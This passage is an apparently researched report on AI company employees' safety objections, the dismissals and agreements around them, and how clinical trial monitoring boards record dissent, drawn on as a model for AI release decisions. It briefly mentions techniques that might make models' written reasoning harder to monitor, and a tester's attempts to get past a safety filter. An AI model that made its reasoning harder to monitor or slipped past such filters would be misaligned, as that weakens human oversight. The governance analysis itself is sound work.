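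OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he and Sutskever left. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Junior employees usually take concerns to their team lead first, so each closure removed someone who could have taken an objection to senior management.

### Agreements not to criticise

Before May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was weak evidence that they had no complaints. Vox revealed that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

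Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The agreements are among the best-documented facts about OpenAI because the text is public and the company confirmed it, and only Altman's knowledge of them remains in dispute.

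Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms. It told the people who had signed them that it would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained too much influence over what researchers could publish. This is a first-hand account from a named source, but he offered no documents, and OpenAI didn't respond.

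In June 2024 he and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
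- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. They alleged that employees had to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities and give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy upheld the right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

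OpenAI has largely met the first request. It has partly met the second by setting up an anonymous hotline and publishing its policy on raising concerns. It has not accepted the fourth, so an employee who took confidential information to a journalist after trying every internal route would be relying on OpenAI's goodwill.

### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples about children were erroneous, and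 removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Nobody outside Meta knows why approval by several departments, one of which included an ethicist, failed as a safeguard. It could easily have failed if each department considered only its own question. A lawyer might ask whether a rule is legal and an engineer whether staff can apply it consistently, and both could honestly say yes without anyone deciding whether the rule is right. The document's length would make this worse, because each department could read its own part and assume that somebody else had checked the rest. If three departments each had an independent 50% chance of rejecting a bad example, one in eight bad examples would get past all of them. If the departments all tended to miss the same examples, up to half would get through.

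The approvers may also have noticed the examples and accepted them. A list of departments doesn't show what each one thought it was approving, or whether anyone argued against it.

People at Meta had argued over closely related decisions. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In them, child safety staff warned that AI companions could have sexual conversations with users. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still approved access for minors. Meta accused the state of choosing misleading excerpts and said the same messages showed Zuckerberg ordering explicit chatbots to be kept from younger users. The staff's objections are well documented, but it is unclear from the court papers how far he rejected them.

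### Departures from Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind

Few people who have resigned from these companies have publicly blamed a particular release. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits him with bringing three senators from opposing sides of the AI debate behind the same bill.

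Coxon can speak first-hand about his own reasons and the mood at two companies. But his warning was about the race between them, and those posts didn't describe a meeting, document or decision that an outsider could check. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned that February with a similarly general letter. He wrote that he had seen, within the company and in himself, how hard it is to act on one's values.

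CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2026 that Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the same time, three xAI employees who worked on safety announced that they were leaving. Soon afterwards, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. The timing suggests a connection, but the three didn't publicly blame the restrictions or Musk. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that winter. Tech Brew (2026) describes their farewells as amicable, although Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

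Employee protest at Google DeepMind has mostly concerned who uses its technology, rather than whether its models are ready for release. Time reported that nearly 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff in London wanted to join a union, partly because of such work.

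### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's initial explanation that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied a week later in social media posts and a letter to the company's oversight bodies.

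| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour, and joint work with other companies | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he did share |
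| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the safety case programme | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and opened a sensitive email by accident |

Much of the dispute concerns "monitorability", or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni was talking with board members and senior executives to try to get companies to agree to preserve it. In September The Information had published a story, based on a leak, about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and argue that the leak harmed their own work. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised the matter with them.

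Wang's account has the most checkable details. She says she reported the email to the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If so, OpenAI should have her message and the IT requests.

OpenAI rejected the researchers' explanation on 9 October. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or which rules it says they broke.

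The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council, which they describe as responsible for overseeing safety. They didn't ask for their jobs back, but recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, avoid changes that make frontier models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

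None of the three bodies appears to have replied in public. OpenAI's management publicly agreed with the recommendations and gave NPR a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with them. The researchers had feared that the firings would end OpenAI's work with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its first embedded assessors. There are now also fairly strict rules on how employees may talk to assessors.

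The SSC's silence matters most because the committee can halt a release. It isn't clear whether the committee could review a dismissal, but it could ask whether the firings had made safety staff less willing to speak to it. The public doesn't know whether it has asked.

### What is known about the dismissals

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of information. Nobody disputes that Korbak was the technical contact for METR or that two of the three worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang acknowledges opening an executive's email but says it was an accident.

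Several important facts are not established:

- which rules applied when the researchers shared information, and whether OpenAI had made those rules clear
- whether Korbak or Balesni told outsiders anything that their managers had not approved
- whether OpenAI has punished other employees for similar breaches
- whether their views on safety affected the decision to investigate or dismiss them

Both explanations could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle this. Employers often have legitimate reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, including the privacy of other staff and the risk of a lawsuit. But Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason and put nothing in writing, so he can't publish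 the allegation and answer it point by point.

In the letter, none of the three describes opposing a particular release. The case is still relevant to release decisions because people who monitor models and talk to outside evaluators supply much of the evidence for those decisions. If former colleagues of the three now keep their doubts to themselves, the SAG could receive a more reassuring report even though the model is no safer.

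### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also cited the handling of information when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that both had worked on safety. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He says that he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. According to him, OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it, then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a document that contained nothing confidential.

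OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz warned readers that they had heard only Aschenbrenner's side. It is fairly clear that he objected in writing and that his objection reached the directors, but the reason he lost his job is as unclear as in the 2026 cases.

Two similar dismissals might suggest that OpenAI has learned to use information rules as a pretext, but there could also be an innocent explanation. Safety researchers often write about a company's weaknesses and share their work with directors or outside experts, so they have more chances than most employees to break those rules. A fair comparison would include staff outside the safety teams who broke the same rules.

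The dismissal most closely tied to a planned release came in early 2026. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by KFGO. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't show whether her objection to the plan contributed to the firing, or whether she made it in writing.

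### A petition that employers supported

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. About a third of those signatories (394, according to the dismissed researchers' letter) worked at OpenAI. According to the same letter, Wang coined "pacing" in this sense.

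The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they did not say when anyone should use them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a demand to slow down, which goes further than the request.

The petition is also hard to call dissent. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts, and that Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive. Signing showed more disagreement at Meta, where the chief scientist signed the petition but Zuckerberg publicly opposed it on the day it appeared.

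The petition's signatories included Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in late 2025, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both hold or have held posts with power to stop some of their company's work, and both signed a statement that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The petition doesn't object to any particular release or ask any company to hold one back. But an officer who believes what it says about competition may approve a release that he would refuse if he thought rivals would wait.

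### How far the objections went

| Case | First made to | In writing? | How far it went | What happened to the person | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard reviewers, 2023 | Their director | Yes | Senior leaders received an edited review | Not reported | Unnamed sources; the reasons for the edit are disputed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Microsoft | Yes | Microsoft's board, Congress and regulators | Still employed when he went public | First-hand and documented; Microsoft disputes the flaw |
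| GPT-4o staff, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | The press | Not reported | Unnamed sources; the schedule is largely confirmed |
| Meta child safety staff, 2024 | Colleagues and executives | Yes | The chief executive, according to the state's filing | Not reported | Court documents; Meta disputes their meaning |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Colleagues | Yes | The board | Fired | First-hand; the reason for dismissal is disputed |
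| OpenAI safety executive, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | The press | Fired | Second-hand; the reason for dismissal is disputed |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Not reported | Yes, in public posts | Congress | Resigned | First-hand, without documents |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Not reported in detail | Yes, after their dismissal | Three oversight bodies and the public | Fired before they wrote | First-hand; the reasons for dismissal are disputed |

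In the cases where the first step is known, people began by raising their concern inside the company. Jones went to the authorities only after Microsoft and OpenAI had failed to satisfy him. This fits SEC figures, in which most successful whistleblowers had also reported internally. Disclosure to outsiders, which companies sometimes treat as disloyal, was usually a later step in these cases.

Written objections mainly helped outsiders learn afterwards what employees had said, and did not reliably change decisions. Messages from Meta's child safety staff became court evidence about two years after they were sent, and Jones could show exactly what he had told each body. The GPT-4o testers may have objected just as clearly, but without a document, the public knows only that they had too little time.

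Everyone in the table who lost their job worked at OpenAI. That is a reason to look closely at how OpenAI treats dissenters, but eight cases are far too few to rank companies. OpenAI also attracts more press attention than its competitors, and many of its former employees have been free to criticise it since 2024. A researcher who left a less closely watched company under a strict severance agreement would not appear in the table.

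### Accepted objections seldom become news

No objection in the table is known to have stopped a release. We can infer little from this about how often objections succeed, because an employee who persuades her managers has no reason to call a reporter. If Larkfield's CEO had read the tester's results and agreed to a four-week delay, customers would have received the model in June, and the company would have had no reason to announce that it had nearly released a model with a weak filter.

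Employee accounts and leaks can make executives seem to reject objections far more often than they do. Suppose the staff of several companies raise 40 serious objections in a year, and executives accept 30 of them. If reporters learn of only one accepted objection and four rejected ones, it will seem to the public that executives rejected 80% of objections, when they actually rejected 25%.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Employees with the most to fear may never complain, and some who do may accept a settlement and stay silent. These missing objections are likely to be among those that companies handled worst. Press stories therefore show that objections can fail, and sometimes how, but not how often. Outsiders could work out the rate only if a company published how many objections it received before its releases and how many led it to change something.

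## How clinical trial monitoring boards record advice and disagreement

Researchers testing a new treatment on patients often ask a small group of outsiders to look at the results while the trial is running and advise whether it should continue. This group is called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or a data and safety monitoring board. Trials have used these committees since the early 1960s, so medicine has had much longer than AI companies to work out who should see the evidence, who should decide and what to write down.

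The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, gives its main advice on data monitoring committees in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA proposed a replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which it still listed as a draft in July 2026. Both documents are mostly recommendations. US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent, though funders such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) often insist on one.

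British trials often start from a template, the *Charter for DMCs*, which the DAMOCLES research group published in 2005. For example, Watkins's *Data Monitoring Committee Charter* (2022) adapted it for a trial of antidepressants after a first episode of psychosis.

### Why outsiders see the results first

In a typical large trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. If the trial is "blinded", the patients and their doctors don't know who is getting which. Unblinded interim results show how the two groups compare before the trial ends.

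Somebody has to look at that comparison, because it is the only way to detect some harms. People with diabetes often have heart attacks, so a single heart attack in a trial of a diabetes drug is weak evidence that the drug is harmful. Forty heart attacks among patients on the drug and 20 among those on placebo would be alarming, but no doctor would notice the difference if the patients were spread across 50 hospitals.

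The FDA advises against letting a trial's sponsor, the company or agency responsible for it, see the results while the trial is running. The sponsor may want the drug to succeed, and knowing the results could also bias any changes it makes to the trial. Suppose that, halfway through, another study suggests the trial should count strokes as well as heart attacks. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can make the change fairly. If it already knows that the drug seems to prevent strokes, the change will bias the trial in the drug's favour, and nobody will be able to measure by how much.

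Doctors in the trial shouldn't see the results either, because they might recruit different patients or watch some of them more closely. The FDA worries that someone who knows the results could reveal them through a facial expression.

### Who appoints and pays the members

The sponsor usually chooses the members, often picks the chair, and pays them. The FDA acknowledges that DMCs are therefore "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". It relies on rules about conflicts of interest to limit the problem:

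- Apart from their fees for serving on the committee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. The 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors.
- They shouldn't treat patients in the trial or help to run it.
- They shouldn't have strong views about whether the treatment works, which the FDA calls an "intellectual" conflict.

DAMOCLES adds a form on which members declare their interests, including shares, paid speeches, "emotional involvement in the trial" and a career tied to the treatment. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) recommends that members update their declarations at every meeting, and that committees meet in neutral places that are not particularly luxurious.

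A committee can have as few as three members. Most include at least one statistician and doctors who know the disease, and some also include an ethicist or someone with the disease. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most, since leading specialists have often worked with companies that make drugs for the disease. CTTI therefore accepts minor past connections if the member discloses them.

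Recruitment to monitoring boards depends heavily on personal contacts. Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 board members from nine countries for *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*. Most had joined after a colleague recommended or invited them, and only one had received training specifically for the job. A member who joined through a colleague on the trial may find it awkward to recommend stopping it, even with no money at stake.

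### The charter and the closed minutes

Each committee works under a charter agreed with the sponsor, ideally before the first patient joins. The FDA wants the charter to list the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, who may attend each part of a meeting and how many members must be present. It also wants the charter to cover how to remove a member, including how to inform the FDA and explain why. A sponsor that followed this advice couldn't remove a member who kept raising objections without explaining the removal to the FDA.

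Meetings usually have an open session and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and lead researchers can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data, but nobody compares the treatment groups. Only the board members and the statistician presenting the results normally attend the closed session.

The committee keeps separate minutes for the open and closed parts of its meetings. The closed minutes summarise the discussion of the unblinded results and give the reasons for the recommendation. They normally stay within the committee until the trial ends, when the FDA can ask for them. Members therefore record their reasons before anyone knows the trial's outcome, knowing that a regulator may read them later.

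| Record | What is in it | Who sees it during the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open report | Recruitment, dropouts and data quality for all patients together | The committee and the sponsor, which can pass it on |
| Closed report | Benefits and harms by treatment group | The committee and its statistician |
| Closed minutes | Discussion of those results and the reasons for the advice | The committee |
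| Recommendation | The advice, with as little data as the sponsor needs to act on it | The sponsor, then ethics boards and the FDA where appropriate |

### A stopping rule in numbers

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are equally good. If they look at the results only once, they treat a difference as real when it is more than 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. But a committee that applied the same test at each of five looks would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

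Committees deal with this by agreeing in advance on stricter boundaries. A common set, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, requires much stronger evidence than usual at the first look and only slightly stronger evidence at the last. With five equally spaced looks, each boundary is about 2.04 divided by the square root of the fraction of the data collected so far. At the first look, this is 2.04/√0.2, or 4.56.

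Suppose a company is testing a heart drug on 10,000 patients, half of whom get a placebo. It plans to run the trial until 500 patients have died, and the committee reviews the results after every 100 deaths. Because the groups are the same size, the difference between them, measured in standard errors, is roughly the gap in deaths divided by the square root of the total number of deaths.

| Deaths so far | Boundary in standard errors | Smallest difference that crosses it in the drug's favour |
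| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.56 | 27 on the drug, 73 on placebo |
| 200 | 3.23 | 77 and 123 |
| 300 | 2.63 | 127 and 173 |
| 400 | 2.28 | 177 and 223 |
| 500 | 2.04 | 227 and 273 |

The gap is 46 deaths in every row. A gap of that size is very surprising after 100 deaths but much less so after 500, which is why the boundary falls.

At the third look, the committee finds 128 deaths on the drug and 172 on placebo. The gap of 44 is 2.54 standard errors, which would easily pass the ordinary test but falls just short of the boundary. If one more of the 300 deaths had been on placebo instead of the drug, the result would have crossed it. If the committee waits and the next 200 deaths split evenly, the final gap will be 1.97 standard errors and the trial will narrowly fail.

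The sponsor and the committee agreed in advance what to count, when to look at the data and how large a gap would justify stopping the trial, but they could not settle everything. Suppose nine patients on the drug have had liver failure, compared with one on placebo. The stopping boundary is based only on deaths, so the committee members have to judge whether 44 fewer deaths outweigh eight more liver failures, and whether the gap in liver failures is due to chance.

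The FDA treats the boundaries as guidelines. A committee usually recommends stopping when a result crosses a boundary, but doesn't have to. Stopping early for benefit when the result hasn't crossed a boundary is riskier, because the chance of a false positive is no longer limited to 5%. The FDA usually accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. DAMOCLES recommends that the committee record its reasons whenever it disregards a stopping guideline, which is the closest its charter comes to requiring an explanation for a disputed judgement.

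### One meeting, from report to decision

The third look at the heart drug might go like this:

1. A statistician with no other role in the trial prepares the results and sends them to the members two weeks ahead. The report labels the groups A and B, and the key comes separately in case someone loses a copy.
2. In the open session, the sponsor explains why two hospitals have been slow to send data. Its staff then leave.
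3. In the closed session, the statistician presents the deaths and the liver failures. The members can ask for further analyses without informing the sponsor, which might otherwise guess what was worrying them.
4. The members discuss whether to stop the trial, change it, suspend recruitment or carry on. They decide that it should continue, with monthly liver tests and a new warning to patients.
5. The chair sends the sponsor this recommendation and the reasons for it, with just enough data on liver failure to justify the change. The figures on deaths stay with the committee.
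6. The sponsor decides whether to accept the advice.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the monitoring committee's advice, even when the committee recommends stopping the trial. The FDA will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. If the committee recommends no changes, its report can be a single sentence saying so.

The sponsor must also investigate whether the law requires it to report the liver finding to the FDA as a serious and unexpected reaction to the drug. Changes to the trial must go to each hospital's ethics board, and to the FDA where its rules require. The FDA recommends that sponsors report all the committee's safety recommendations, even those about less serious harms.

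If the sponsor rejects the advice, CTTI recommends that the sponsor and the committee first try to agree. If they can't, the sponsor makes the final decision, but should send regulators and ethics boards that decision, the reasons for it, and the committee's written recommendation. The regulators and ethics boards can then act on their own judgement. For instance, an ethics board could withdraw approval for the trial at its hospital.

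DAMOCLES suggests that the committee meet with the body that rejected its advice, with a senior member of the trial's staff or an outside expert as chair. Everyone present would often have to see the confidential results, which could make it hard to continue the trial fairly.

### Votes and minority views

Neither FDA document recommends recording how committee members voted or what a minority thought, although the 2024 draft says the charter should distinguish voting members from non-voting ones. The FDA wants a chair who can integrate different points of view and move the members towards consensus.

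DAMOCLES recommends that monitoring board members make every effort to reach a unanimous decision. If they can't, they can vote, but they normally shouldn't include details of the vote in their report, because these might reveal something about the results. For example, a sponsor that learned of a three-to-two vote to continue would know that the data had worried some members.

The template protects dissenters in smaller ways. It suggests that the chair speak last, so that other members don't just agree with the chair. Under the template, the chair should also call any members who were absent when the committee was considering major action, and arrange another discussion if they disagree. But a member who loses the argument has no right to attach a dissent, and the closed minutes could omit her name and still be complete.

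Few studies examine what committees do in practice. Members told Hinga and colleagues that their discussions often, but not always, involved building consensus. One said members settled disagreements by going back to the charter, while another rarely needed to look at it. The study can't establish how often committees vote or split, because it relies on 22 interviews and recruited partly through personal contacts. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, a 2017 review of 162 articles, found six surveys of how people monitor trials, but none focused on when boards share interim results with others.

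A monitoring committee has a good reason to keep its votes secret while a trial is running, but that reason largely disappears once the results are out. DAMOCLES suggests that the published paper summarise the timing and conclusions of the committee's meetings, and that the charter specify when members may speak about them, for example 12 months after publication. It does not suggest publishing the votes, so a split is most likely to become public when the trial is famous.

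### A divided board and the oestrogen trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a set of large studies run by the NIH, included a trial of oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether oestrogen prevented heart disease. They gave 5,310 women oestrogen and the rest a placebo, and planned to continue the trial until 2005.

By late 2003 oestrogen seemed to have little or no effect on heart disease, but it was causing strokes. The results published in the journal JAMA in 2004 included 158 strokes among the women on oestrogen and 118 among those on placebo, or about 12 extra strokes a year for every 10,000 women. Oestrogen also prevented about six hip fractures a year per 10,000 women.

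Some members of the monitoring board wanted to end the treatment, while others wanted to continue it and inform the women about the risk of stroke. As the sponsor, the NIH had to decide, and it stopped the treatment in February 2004, about a year early. It considered the extra strokes unacceptable in healthy women, especially when the drug was unlikely to protect their hearts.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Another year of treatment would have caused about six more strokes among the women taking oestrogen, but it might also have settled whether oestrogen lowered the risk of breast cancer. Breast cancer had been 23% less common in the oestrogen group, though chance could just about explain the difference. Longer follow-up later strengthened the evidence for this benefit. Members could agree on these figures and still disagree about how much risk the women should bear for the sake of future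 patients.

Because the board gave no single recommendation, the NIH did not override it. The division became public, and in 2007 board members published an account of their work on the hormone trials, which the FDA cites in its draft guidance. This is unusually good evidence about a disagreement, but the trial had drawn worldwide attention, and its sponsor was a public agency with no product to sell.

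### AstraZeneca's announcement

In March 2021, the monitoring board for a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine objected to how the company had publicized the results. The trial had more than 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States. On 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness, based on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February.

The board had seen later data. That night it wrote to AstraZeneca and to two US government agencies supporting the trial, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Within hours, NIAID publicly reported the board's concern that the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked. According to The Washington Post, which obtained the letter, the board thought the vaccine's efficacy might be between 69% and 74%.

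AstraZeneca replied that it had planned the interim analysis and its cut-off date in advance. On 25 March it published a fuller analysis, with 190 cases and an effectiveness of 76%. The final published figure was 74%. The board was right that newer data would lower the estimate, but the vaccine still worked well. Some scientists worried that the public quarrel would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

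The board was not recommending a stop or change to the trial, so the usual procedure for rejected advice didn't apply. CTTI expects direct contact between boards and regulators to be rare and wants charters to specify how it would work. The board could easily write to people outside the company because the government had organised it and it was already monitoring several Covid-19 vaccine trials. A board appointed by a company for a single trial might have had nobody else to write to. Escalating also let the board correct the public record while people still cared about the answer, whereas closed minutes would not have been released until the trial was over.

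### A sponsor that revealed interim results

Orexigen, an American drug company, damaged its own trial by publishing results that it should have kept secret. Researchers randomly assigned about 8,900 overweight and obese people to placebo or Contrave, the company's weight-loss drug, to test whether the drug was safe for the heart. The FDA wanted early evidence that Contrave didn't double the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Orexigen could therefore seek approval using an analysis done after a quarter of the planned number of these events had occurred, but it was supposed to restrict who saw the results.

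At that point, 35 people on the drug and 59 on placebo had suffered one of these events, which looked like a 41% reduction in risk. In March 2015, Orexigen disclosed the result in a patent and an investor filing.

The apparent benefit was about 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass the ordinary test. But with a quarter of the data, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would be 2.04/√0.25, or about 4.1. The trial's design didn't provide for claiming a benefit at that stage, and the estimate was much too uncertain to support one. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, and the estimated reduction had shrunk to 12%, which could easily be due to chance.

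The trial's academic leaders objected to the disclosure and recommended ending the trial, since patients and doctors now had reason to believe that the drug protected the heart. The trial stopped in May 2015 without reliably establishing how Contrave affects the heart, and the FDA required the company to run another one. The sponsor was at fault, and a monitoring committee that keeps its own papers secret still can't stop a sponsor from publishing results it already has.

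### Written dissent over eteplirsen

After a trial ends, the regulator decides whether patients can have the treatment, and its staff may disagree too. One of the best-documented disputes concerned eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease gradually destroys boys' muscles because their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. The main clinical study included only 12 boys.

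In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted seven to six against accelerated approval, which requires only evidence that a drug is reasonably likely to help. The FDA's own review team also opposed approval. In a later set of 12 patients, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks, and the reviewers doubted that such a small increase would benefit anyone.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, disagreed and decided in July to approve the drug. She thought the increase was reasonably likely to help and that the FDA should be flexible when a disease was fatal and patients had few options. She had the authority to override both the advisers and the reviewers, and she set out her reasons in a memo.

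Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, appealed within days under the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes. He argued in writing that the drug might be no better than a "scientifically elegant placebo" and that approving it would give families false hope. An internal board led by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined the dispute and warned in its report that approval on such evidence could discourage companies from developing drugs that worked. The appeal then went to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority.

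The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016, on condition that Sarepta ran a further trial to confirm that it helped patients. It also published Woodcock's memo, Unger's appeal and Califf's decision. Unger lost the appeal, but outsiders can read what he predicted, who answered him and why they disagreed. Few disputes inside a monitoring committee have left such a complete public record. One reason is that the FDA had no interim results to protect by then, so it could name Unger and publish his arguments without harming a trial. Families who wanted the drug had to wait about two months for the appeal to be decided.

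## How far formal dissent procedures carry over to AI releases

AI developers could copy much of what clinical trial boards do. But a trial's sponsor can reject its board's advice, so copying the boards would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. Trial boards also usually give a single joint recommendation, which is little help to a lone dissenter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have procedures for individual dissent.

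### Six features of trial boards

| Feature of a trial board | Closest equivalent in AI | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members independent of the decision-maker | Anthropic's external reviewers and the LTBT; OpenAI's SSC | They would have to give a view before each major release |
| Access to confidential results | The SAG sees OpenAI's full test reports, but its members are company leaders; outside assessors see some models | Independent reviewers would need a right to the results |
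| Rules set in advance | Capability thresholds in safety frameworks | Companies would also have to set pass marks for safeguards before testing them |
| Written recommendation | OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning | The CEO would have to answer in writing, and the board would have to receive both documents |
| Retained closed record | Anthropic's board and the LTBT receive internal feedback on Risk Reports | The record would have to cover every release and include minority views |
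| A regulator who can ask for the record | The European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act | The law would have to require companies to record disagreement in the first place |

Setting rules in advance is probably the easiest of these changes to make. If OpenAI had published a minimum refusal rate before testing Astra, for example, readers could have checked the 91.5% result against it.

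The procedure in the last row is the hardest for AI companies to copy. A drug company that ignores its monitoring board still has to persuade the FDA to approve the drug, and the FDA can read the board's minutes. An AI company that rejects advice doesn't have to persuade a regulator, because no American regulator has to approve a model before its release.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trial boards count the same outcome in two similar groups. An AI release has no agreed outcome to count and no control group, because nobody can release a model to only half the world and compare the results. The previous model can serve as a rough substitute for a control group. A company can also calculate how often a pass mark would give the wrong result. The Larkfield tester said she would accept a filter that let her through at most once in 200 attempts. If the retrained filter still failed 5.5%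 of the time, it would pass her test by luck about once in 6,500 tries. A filter with a 1% failure rate would pass about 40% of the time. These figures assume that each attempt is independent and that real attackers resemble the tester, which is a much bigger assumption than trial boards make about their patients.

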